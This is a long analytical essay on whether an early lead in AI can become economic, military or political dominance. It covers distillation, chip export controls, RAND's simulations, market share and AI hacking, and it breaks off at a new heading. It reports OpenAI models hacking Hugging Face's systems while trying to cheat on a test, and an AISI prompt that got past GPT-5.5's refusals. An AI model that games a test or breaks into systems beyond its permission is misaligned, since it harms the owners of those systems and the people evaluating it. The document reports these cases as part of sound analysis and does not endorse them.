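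In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects developers to distill more and more from open-weight models, which are easier to modify and strong enough to train other models well. A leader would then gain little by blocking most distillers, since if one got through and published its model, all the others could distill from that. Open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, so they help companies further back more than they help the closest rival.

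The supply of open models depends on a few companies' decisions. Meta, once the best-known advocate of open weights, has been backing away from them, while the success of R1 persuaded the Chinese company Baidu to publish its models. Ball complained that open-weight models reduce the commercial return on frontier models, and said they help slow AI down. On his account, a free model can take revenue the leader needs to build its next model, even if the free model never catches up.

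Theft of model weights would be the fastest way to catch up, because the thief gets a finished model without training it. It could work even on a model that its developer had never released. But the leader would go on to build a better model, and the thief would need a great many chips to run the stolen one as a research workforce. CNAS reports that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from hackers and disloyal employees. American officials called Moonshot's alleged conduct "stealing" and a "heist", but they were describing distillation rather than theft of weights.

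The more research AI does by itself, the more a rival would gain by stealing the leader's model. A rival that stole a good chatbot in 2023 would have gained little more than the chatbot itself. But an AI able to replace human researchers would also be the main input to the leader's next model, so a rival that stole one could close much of the gap if it had enough chips.

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

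A follower may be able to catch up by buying the leader's AI instead of stealing it. In Parker Whitfill's scenario, a fast follower uses OpenAI's GPT-8 to build a GPT-9 and takes the lead without paying for the earlier steps.

A follower could also use the leader's model to help with its own AI research. It could ask GPT-8 to write training code, design experiments and interpret the results, whereas in distillation it would train its model on GPT-8's outputs. These research requests look like ordinary programming work, so a filter that searches for thousands of nearly identical prompts might miss them. Whitfill doubted that OpenAI would have the legal or technical means to stop competitors from using GPT-8 this way.

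The argument is stronger on cost than on speed. If OpenAI used GPT-8 internally for three months before releasing it, OpenAI would be three months into the work on GPT-9 when the follower got access to GPT-8. The follower would overtake OpenAI only by working faster from then on, which would be difficult with fewer chips. But even if it never overtook OpenAI, the follower could stay a few months behind at a fraction of the price, and investors might then wonder why they should pay for the expensive steps.

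OpenAI could respond by not selling GPT-8 at all. Of 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, and the researchers came from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere.

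The finer breakdown is less lopsided. Twenty of the 25 gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. The sample was also small and far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors. Another reason, given in ten, was that computing power is scarce, and chips that serve customers can't do research at the same time. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. If so, a company would need to charge customers a lot before selling access became a better use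 of its chips than research.

### What it costs to withhold a model

Research progress does not cover a company's current expenses, however. Financial pressure came up in ten interviews as a reason for companies to release their models. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that they do this by showing investors growing revenue. A company that withdrew its products could immediately move all its chips to research, but this would be a one-time gain, and the lost income would reduce the number of chips it could buy every year afterwards.

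Withholding therefore makes more sense in a short race than in a long one. A company that expected to reach overwhelming superiority within six months might accept the lost sales. If the race lasted five years, a rival that kept selling might end up with more money, more chips and better AI.

Customers also have alternatives. In November 2026, OpenAI matched Claude Fable 5.2 eight days after its release. If Anthropic had withheld Fable 5.2, its customers could have switched to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and followers looking for a model to distil could have used it too. When several companies have similarly capable models, no single company can keep that capability from followers. All of them would have to withhold their models, and each would earn more by selling while the others held back. Secrecy is therefore most effective for a company that is already far ahead, because no rival sells a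 comparable model.

A company can also withhold only its best model. One PhD student whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected developers to train a large model, keep it to themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Anthropic similarly limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview. A company that does this keeps most of its revenue, but its customers, including rivals, still get a model not far below its best.

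Governments might not permit complete secrecy either. Seven interviews raised the possibility of official intervention, and one participant imagined an FBI raid.

### Chips

A rival that had all of the leader's ideas would still need the computing power to use them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The differences between the largest American companies are much smaller. The AI Futures Project estimates that even Google had at most about three times as much computing power as OpenAI.

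Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the whole difference through better algorithms, copying and distillation together. The gap in computing power between the United States and China has probably not changed much so far, which may be why the gap in capability has stayed fairly constant. But American companies are building data centres with millions of chips each, while Chinese companies face export controls and a lagging domestic chip industry. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

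Chinese developers have partly got round the controls by renting American chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to limit this by requiring licences when overseas data centres supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. The rule could also push Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 into 2027.

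If each Moonshot release brought the same improvement as before but took twice as long, Moonshot would progress at half its old speed. If it had been keeping pace with the Americans, it would now fall about six months further behind every year. The loss might be smaller, since a company with more time between releases can put more improvements into each one, and Moonshot may not lose all its access.

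The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and the crackdown on distillation as a joint squeeze by the US government and American AI companies. The two measures reinforce each other. Distillation saves chips because the American company's data centres produce the training data, so a developer that loses both its rented chips and its access to Claude has to do more of the computing itself, with fewer chips.

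Some banned chips also get past controls of this kind. A White House official claimed that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, though the head of Nvidia disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Epoch AI thinks the gap between the US and China is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It is less sure about later years, because China may learn to make enough good chips of its own.

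Export controls protect an American lead over China, but they don't give Anthropic, OpenAI or Google an advantage over one another, because all three can buy American chips. A company that wanted to pull ahead of all its rivals would have to outspend the other large American AI companies.

### Do followers try harder?

Economists have some reason to expect followers to innovate more than leaders. Suppose the leading firm earns $60 million a year, a smaller competitor earns $10 million, and whoever invents the next product will earn $70 million. The leader would gain only $10 million by replacing its own product, but the competitor would gain $60 million.

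The leader also has something to lose if a competitor gets there first. But Jennifer Reinganum (1983) analysed races in which nobody knows when the invention will come, and the leader keeps collecting its current profits while it waits. It therefore has less reason to hurry, and the challenger may invest more. Josh Lerner (1997) looked for this pattern among makers of computer disk drives, who competed to store the most data in a given space, and found that firms behind the leader tended to innovate more.

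The theory applies only partly to AI. It assumes that the leader has comfortable profits to protect, and leading AI companies mostly don't, because they spend so much on research. If they also believe the next model could be enormously valuable, current sales give them little reason to slow down. OpenAI hasn't behaved like a complacent leader, since it has repeatedly replaced its own top-scoring model.

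A leading AI company can also use its best model for research before anyone else has it, whereas a disk drive doesn't help its maker design the next one. Testing ideas in AI also requires large experiments, and Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing power.

In some economic models, firms far behind the leader give up the race. Anthropic and OpenAI are close enough for either to gain a great deal from one good release, so the one behind has a strong reason to compete hard. A developer with a tenth of their computing power is much less likely to win that way, and may do better by copying the leaders cheaply and selling a slightly worse model for less.

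## Can a lead in AI become lasting economic dominance?

A lead in AI could become lasting economic dominance if the leader's advances produced further advances faster than rivals could copy them. In RAND's simulations, the leader ends up with 100 times the follower's income in about half of the runs, but mainly because most runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start. Leads in the actual AI market have so far been much less durable. OpenAI had about twice Anthropic's revenue in January 2026, but Anthropic was ahead by the summer.

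### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, by RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, models a leader and a follower, each of which could be one country or a group of allies. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their technology is, how widely they use AI (deployment), and how much hardware they have to run it on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader's level is about twice the follower's, and 4.6 means it is about 100 times as high.

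Apart from the leader's initial head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − hardware penalty
change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The three λ terms give the rate at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. They are usually negative, because followers copy technology, adopt AI and build data centres. A λ of −0.14 halves a gap in about five years. β measures how much a country's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much its use spreads as it improves. μ measures how much of an income advantage goes into extra hardware. The hardware penalty applies when the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, since AI can't run without chips and power. When hardware is short, a country learns only from the AI it can run.

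If investment responds quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap. Slow investment delays the income gap but does not stop it from growing.

### How a gap can feed itself

An intelligence explosion is the simplest route to dominance in the model. It makes λx positive, so a technology gap widens by itself.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative, through what RAND calls the development flywheel. Wider use improves the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. With enough hardware, the gaps grow if

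β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose the technology gap and the deployment gap would each close at 14% a year on their own. The right-hand side is then 0.14 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, and two equal gaps shrink by about 4% a year. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, and the gaps grow by about 6% a year. A modest change in how much countries learn from using AI can therefore determine whether the follower catches up.

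The third route, the hardware moat, works when chips are scarce. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and earns more again. For this to happen,

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Suppose the technology gap closes at 14% a year and the hardware gap at 20%. If μ is 0.05, which in RAND's calibration means putting roughly 5% of national output into additional AI infrastructure each year, the hardware moat requires β to be above 0.42. If μ is 0.02, or roughly 2% of output, β would have to be about 1.3, which is outside the range RAND considers, so the moat needs very large investment.

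There is little evidence on how large β and ρ are. RAND says neither has any empirical precedent and tries every value from 0 to 1 for each.

### How strong is the explosion?

RAND lets λx range from −0.30 to 0.50. The upper limit comes from a short calculation based on Eth and Davidson's work on the software intelligence explosion:

1. AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of 1.4 a year in logarithms.
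2. Automating AI research makes progress about four times as fast, so the leader gains three times the old rate on top of it.
3. Half of this software progress improves technology across the economy.
4. A quarter of the gain survives as a lasting gap, after the follower has copied the rest.

Together these give

0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

which RAND rounds down to 0.5. The least certain number is the quarter in the last step, for which RAND offers no evidence. If only a tenth of the gain survived copying, the result would be 0.21.

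The calculation also has a more basic problem. It shows that if only the leader had automated AI research, it would add about 0.5 to the gap each year, whatever the gap's size. But in RAND's equation λx multiplies the existing gap, so the amount added each year depends on the gap's size. The two amounts are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. With a λx of 0.5, the gap grows too slowly below that ratio and too fast above it, with no limit.

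The next table shows how extreme this becomes. It starts with a leader whose technology is 10% better, and ignores deployment and hardware.

| λx | Leader ÷ follower after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 1.30 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 million | a number with 912 digits |

No real economy could behave like the bottom row. RAND acknowledges that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though at a very large size. The simulations don't include this effect, so they are better at showing whether a lead grows than how large it gets.

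### What the simulations found

RAND ran the model 4,000 times with different random values, and each run simulated 20 years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gained extra technology, deployment and hardware. Investment was either fast or slow.

| Head start | Gap closes (fast / slow investment) | Gap grows, but stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
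|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

To get 100 times as far ahead in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

About a fifth of the runs converge however long the head start is. The feedback terms determine whether a gap grows, and the head start determines only its initial size. A longer head start therefore makes outcomes more extreme but doesn't make divergence more likely.

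In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. RAND still counts these as decisive economic advantages because the gap is growing, although the follower would hardly be helpless.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Of the other 82, the hardware moat accounted for 80 and the development flywheel for two. The median time to a 100-fold gap was about 10 years with an intelligence explosion, though some runs took only three years, and about 14.5 years without one.

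The flywheel almost never succeeds because the leader runs short of hardware as it uses more AI. The flywheel then stalls unless the leader can also pay for more chips. When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel's condition is easy to meet, and with RAND's ranges, about 86% of the runs without an explosion should satisfy it.

### How much depends on the assumptions

RAND draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is above zero. Because every run with a positive λx diverges, this range builds the disputed conclusion into well over half of the runs. RAND chose wide ranges to explore what could happen and says the results are not forecasts, so they do not imply a 50% chance of dominance.

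The published counts allow a rough correction. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. For someone who thinks a positive λx has probability p, the chance of a 100-fold gap is therefore

p × 78% + (1 − p) × 5%

This gives about 13% if p is 10%, 24% if p is 25%, and 42% if p is 50%.

Someone certain that an intelligence explosion will happen could still choose a low p, because a positive λx requires the gap between the leader's technology and the follower's to keep widening for up to 20 years. Two countries that automated AI research a few months apart could both have an explosion without a lasting gap between them.

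RAND also assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. If people remain essential for some work, adding more AI raises output by less. RAND works through this case in an appendix and finds that the size and timing of the income gap change, but divergence is still possible. It also assumes that the leader's AI stays under control and does what its operators want. A leader that lost control of its AI might gain no economic advantage at all.

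RAND leaves out some things that could help a leader, such as monopoly pricing and immigration to the richer country. It also leaves out alliances against the leader and most political responses.

### Can the follower stop it?

RAND tested two policies that the follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and infrastructure and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

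| Policy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, without an intelligence explosion | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| Denial, with an explosion | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Containment, without an explosion | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Containment, with an explosion | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Acting earlier helps. Strong denial during an explosion worked about 25% of the time if the follower began while the gap was still small.

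RAND concludes that the timing of denial matters more than its strength. This is true in the explosion runs but less clear in the others, where strong denial worked about three times as often as weak denial and was only slightly less effective when the follower waited somewhat longer.

It is also unclear how a follower would carry out full-stack denial. Today the leader, the United States, restricts chip exports to China. A follower could do the same only if it controlled something that the leader's AI industry needed and couldn't replace.

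### One country outgrowing the rest

Tom Davidson uses a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to RAND's. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), he asks whether the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

Today, extra output does little to create extra workers. With AI and robots that can do all human work, a country could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then keep accelerating. In Davidson's simplest model, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size:

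output after t years = initial output ÷ (1 − k × initial output × t)

Here k is a constant that sets the pace. Suppose one bloc has 60% of world output and grows at 6% a year, while the other has 40% and grows at 4%.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
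| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

As with accelerating returns to research, the larger bloc gains slowly for years and then quickly pulls far ahead of the other, until physical limits slow growth. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much.

The model treats each bloc as self-contained. If countries trade, the size of the whole trading group matters. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so it could not outgrow all other countries combined while they traded with one another. It would first need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise its share that far. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

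Cutting off trade would reduce output, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to learn to build the chip-making machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, they would soon recover the loss, and a leader might accept it. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to negotiate better terms.

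Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. AI supplies thinking, but factories, workers and raw materials are scattered around the world. An American AI company would earn a lot by telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories, but Germans could then take the robots apart to learn how they work. With several American AI companies competing for the business, the German manufacturers might also keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that made its own companies richer. RAND points out that Britain's industrial lead eroded despite active efforts to protect it.

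Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely form of this effort is the United States and its allies excluding authoritarian countries, as export controls on chips already partly do. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it.

Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because others could catch up once it reached the limits of technology. Davidson argues that the leader could stay ahead by using its temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would have an advantage that nobody could copy.

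### What usually happens to pioneers

Companies offer a much longer record to learn from than AI superpowers do. In the 1980s, business schools taught that the first company in a market would usually keep the lead. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the research and found three main ways this could happen. The pioneer can stay ahead in technology through experience or patents, buy up scarce assets before anyone else, and benefit from customers who find it costly to switch. But followers can copy the pioneer's work cheaply, wait until it is clear what customers want, adopt a newer technology, or exploit an established company's slowness to change.

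Many of the early studies were seriously flawed because they included only companies that had survived. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used old newspapers, magazines and books to find out who had really been first. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine described Howard Johnson's, not McDonald's, as the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success among restaurant chains.

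Among 36 types of product, 47% of pioneers had failed and only 11% still led their markets. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, compared with about 30% in earlier studies. In the newer markets, the pioneer typically led for only five years. Companies that led when sales began to grow quickly did better. They had entered on average 13 years after the pioneer, but only 8% failed and more than half still led their markets.

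According to research described in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, pioneers are more likely to keep their advantage when both the market and its technology change slowly. When European mobile networks moved from 2G to 3G, the companies that had been first with 2G lost their advantages in market share and profit. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* adds that pioneers do worse in markets where customers care most about quality, and where later entrants have better technology.

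Those are unfavourable conditions for an AI pioneer. Models improve every few months, and customers care a great deal about quality. But AI might not follow the usual pattern, because its makers can also use it for their own research.

### Who leads the AI market?

OpenAI was the early leader in selling language models to businesses but, by one count, lost that lead within two years. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, when Anthropic had 32% and Google had 20%. Willison (2024) quotes Menlo's figures for 2024, which put OpenAI at 34% and Anthropic at 24%, up from 12% the year before.

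Other surveys still put OpenAI first. a16z, another venture capital firm, found that 78% of the corporate technology chiefs it surveyed used OpenAI's models in their products or operations, compared with 44% for Anthropic. It also found that OpenAI received about 56% of spending. SaaStr reports a survey of about 500 businesses in which OpenAI's reach fell from 62% in September 2025 to 56% in March 2026. Anthropic's rose from 21% to 48% over the year to March. The surveys differ on which company was ahead, but they all show OpenAI's lead shrinking.

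Revenue changed even faster. The Chinese-language report 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic ARR达741亿美元，大幅领先OpenAI，但增速开始放缓* gives estimates from a tracking company of each developer's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year:

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| January | $21.4 billion | $10.2 billion |
| April (Anthropic), May (OpenAI) | $33.0 billion | $35.6 billion |
| July | $41.3 billion | $74.1 billion |

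The July estimate for Anthropic may be too high, because Begeek's *La folle ascension d’Anthropic face à OpenAI* (2026) gives $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI in mid-August. But there is little doubt that Anthropic was ahead. Its actual sales overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026).

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to a regulatory filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The size of its lead over OpenAI depends on how sales through partners are counted. Parekh's comparison of the two companies, *AI* (2026), puts OpenAI at about $70 billion when those sales are counted in full, as Anthropic counts them. Without that adjustment, OpenAI was at about $50 billion. Anthropic was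 therefore ahead by about 16% with the adjustment and 62% without it.

The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic is a useful test of RAND's hardware moat, in which the richer competitor buys more chips and pulls further ahead. OpenAI had twice Anthropic's revenue in January but lost the lead within months. In RAND's model, an income gap leads directly to a hardware gap, but one reason Anthropic caught up is that investors gave it enough money to compete before its own sales could have paid for it.

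The same figures also show how valuable a lead in coding can be. The firm behind the survey in SaaStr's report attributes much of Anthropic's growth to coding assistants. A company whose AI was clearly the best at programming could presumably win customers at least as quickly, but it might not keep them or make much money from them. Anthropic made only a small operating profit in the quarter when it overtook OpenAI. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's growth then slowed in the third quarter and executives had to reassure investors. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company warned in its filing that growth may slow sharply.

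### GitHub Copilot and the cost of switching

Microsoft's GitHub introduced Copilot in 2021, and it became the first widely used AI coding assistant. GitHub had a large advantage because millions of programmers already kept their code there. Copilot is still a major product, but programmers also took up newer tools such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, which could make changes across a whole project. GitHub began offering Anthropic's and Google's models inside Copilot alongside OpenAI's.

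Customers can change models fairly easily because many already use several. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of corporate technology chiefs use three or more model families, up from 68% a year earlier. In Menlo's 2024 survey, the most common reasons companies gave for changing models were security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%).

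Competition also limits what a leader can charge. Anthropic and OpenAI had the same top price in November 2026, according to Parekh. A company with a decisive advantage would not need to match its rival's price, though matching prices don't prove that competition is fierce. Older abilities also lose value quickly. The cost of running a model of a given quality falls by about 90% in a year at the rate Eth and Davidson estimate. A company can charge a high price for being first only until others offer the same quality for much less.

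### What would make the market winner-take-all?

Leadership in technology, one of the three advantages that Montgomery and Lieberman identified, would be enough for lasting dominance if one company's AI stayed so far ahead that customers had no real alternative. A lead of a few days or months would be too short unless automated research lengthened it.

Control of scarce assets is a more immediate possible source of lasting dominance. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion. If chips and electricity remain scarce, these contracts could shut out smaller developers. But both leaders have such contracts, so neither would gain a monopoly from them, and the market might end up with two or three winners.

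Switching AI providers could also become harder. An AI agent that a company has used for years might have accumulated information about the company's code, customers and unwritten rules, which a replacement would have to learn from scratch. A business that now sends the same question to three models might hesitate to give three different agents access to its accounts and records.

Network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it, have helped social networks keep out competitors. They make it difficult for even fast followers to challenge an established platform, as UCLA Anderson Review explains. So far they seem weaker for AI models, since one programmer gains little from another's choice of model. But if developers learn a lot from how customers use their products, the most popular model will improve fastest. RAND's β represents this effect, and a high value would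 make the market much more likely to tip towards one company.

Large fixed costs also favor the company with more revenue. Suppose two companies each have to spend $20 billion a year to develop a competitive model. A company with $80 billion in revenue spends a quarter of it, while a company with $40 billion spends half. The smaller company can keep up as long as investors are willing to cover the difference. If they lost confidence, the larger company's lead in revenue could quickly become a lead in technology.

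### From a monopoly to half of world output

Even a monopoly on the best AI would leave a company far from dominating the world economy. Davidson considers how it might get there. The company would need more than half of the world's output, and for that it would need factories, machines and robots as well as AI. The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion would have to double it about nine times:

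$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

If the company's monopoly lasted nine months, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson estimates that once AI could do all human work, physical capital would at first take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would need to keep its monopoly for about nine years, and longer if everyone else's capital was growing too. He originally called the outcome plausible but unlikely. He later came to think it more likely, because a company that had already been through a software intelligence explosion might have AI good enough to make factories multiply much faster.

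Anthropic's spending commitments are already close to $1 trillion, but they are for computing capacity, which cannot build more of itself. About half of the spending falls after 2030.

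## Can a lead in AI become military or political dominance?

A country or company could use better AI to gain power over others before its economy outgrew theirs. It could hack its rivals, design new weapons, plan military operations faster, or take control of a government from inside. With a lead of only a few months, the first three would probably not be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed country. Taking over a government requires less hardware and a smaller advantage, so it is the most plausible route for a company. But the company would have to outmanoeuvre a state that can arrest its managers and seize its data centres.

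### Claude Mythos Preview and the hacking route

*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by a co-author of that scenario, predicts that hacking will be among the first AI skills that matter to governments. Models are already good at programming, and a hacker needs no laboratory or factory. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that a cyberattack takes two skills. The attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to crash the program or take control of the machine.

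Claude Mythos Preview is the best recent test of how much a lead in AI is worth. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost entirely without human help. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

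Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They received up to $100 million in usage credits to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In October, Anthropic gave other qualified security professionals access to its strongest models.

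Organisations then disclosed far more flaws. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives monthly counts for the whole world, and the flaws rated high or critical add up as follows:

| Month | High and critical flaws disclosed |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,718 |
| January 2026 | 2,035 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 |

The rise was similar among 21 major organisations. Their monthly record before the announcement was about 490, and Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 in July.

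Better AI is only part of the explanation, because companies were also spending much more on the search for flaws, and OpenAI started a similar programme in May. Earlier models may have been nearly as good at finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was much better than earlier ones at building exploits, but it was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

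Maintainers have fixed software flaws much more slowly than AI models have found them. By 2 November, maintainers had received reports of 5,087 possible flaws found by Anthropic's models and had fixed 629, about one in eight, according to Anthropic's public count (2026). Some of the rest may be false alarms, but an attacker with a comparable model could find and use the real ones until they are fixed. A head start is therefore worth less to defenders who can't repair software quickly.

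### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on expert hacking tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Anyone could use GPT-5.5. OpenAI had trained it to refuse malicious requests, but in six hours AISI developed a prompt that got round every refusal it tested. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, though AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

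That comparison was unfair to Anthropic, because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. Epoch AI estimated that the version Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. OpenAI had therefore closed much of the gap within weeks, but Anthropic still led.

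Open-weight models took longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Kimi K3, which came out that month, was still well below the newest frontier models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the American counterpart of AISI.)

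Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it on three new simulated networks with Mythos 5, the modestly stronger successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic released in June. The two models performed about equally. At least by this measure, an ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell in April was available about seven months later to anyone with enough chips.

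By then the best closed models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger defences than the earlier ones, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model in July, had failed every time. A follower can match the hacking ability of older models within months and still be unable to defend itself against the newest ones.

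### What hacking can't do alone

Most of AISI's simulations had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so models might do worse against a well-run military network. But AI can break into real systems too. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The models combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

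An attacker who got into a rival's power grid, banks and military networks could do enormous damage, but would not yet control the country. Defenders can disconnect machines, restore backups and repair flaws once they notice an attack. Some military systems have no direct connection to the internet. To take control, the attacker would need troops, or at least a credible threat, before the defenders restored power. The victim could also retaliate with missiles.

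Hacking would be more useful if it crippled the rival's weapons and the rival could not recover. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) gives this as an example of what a serious strategic advantage would require, as opposed to a higher model ranking. Hacking could also be used more narrowly to steal or damage a rival's AI, which could lengthen the attacker's lead without defeating the rival.

A private company that attacked another country's infrastructure would also be committing a crime at home, and its own government would have strong reasons to stop it. Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with American officials and gave its partners access for defensive work only. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that once AI masters hacking, governments will treat AI companies a bit like uranium miners. That would fall short of full nationalisation but leave companies little freedom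 to launch attacks of their own.

### From a better design to a working weapon

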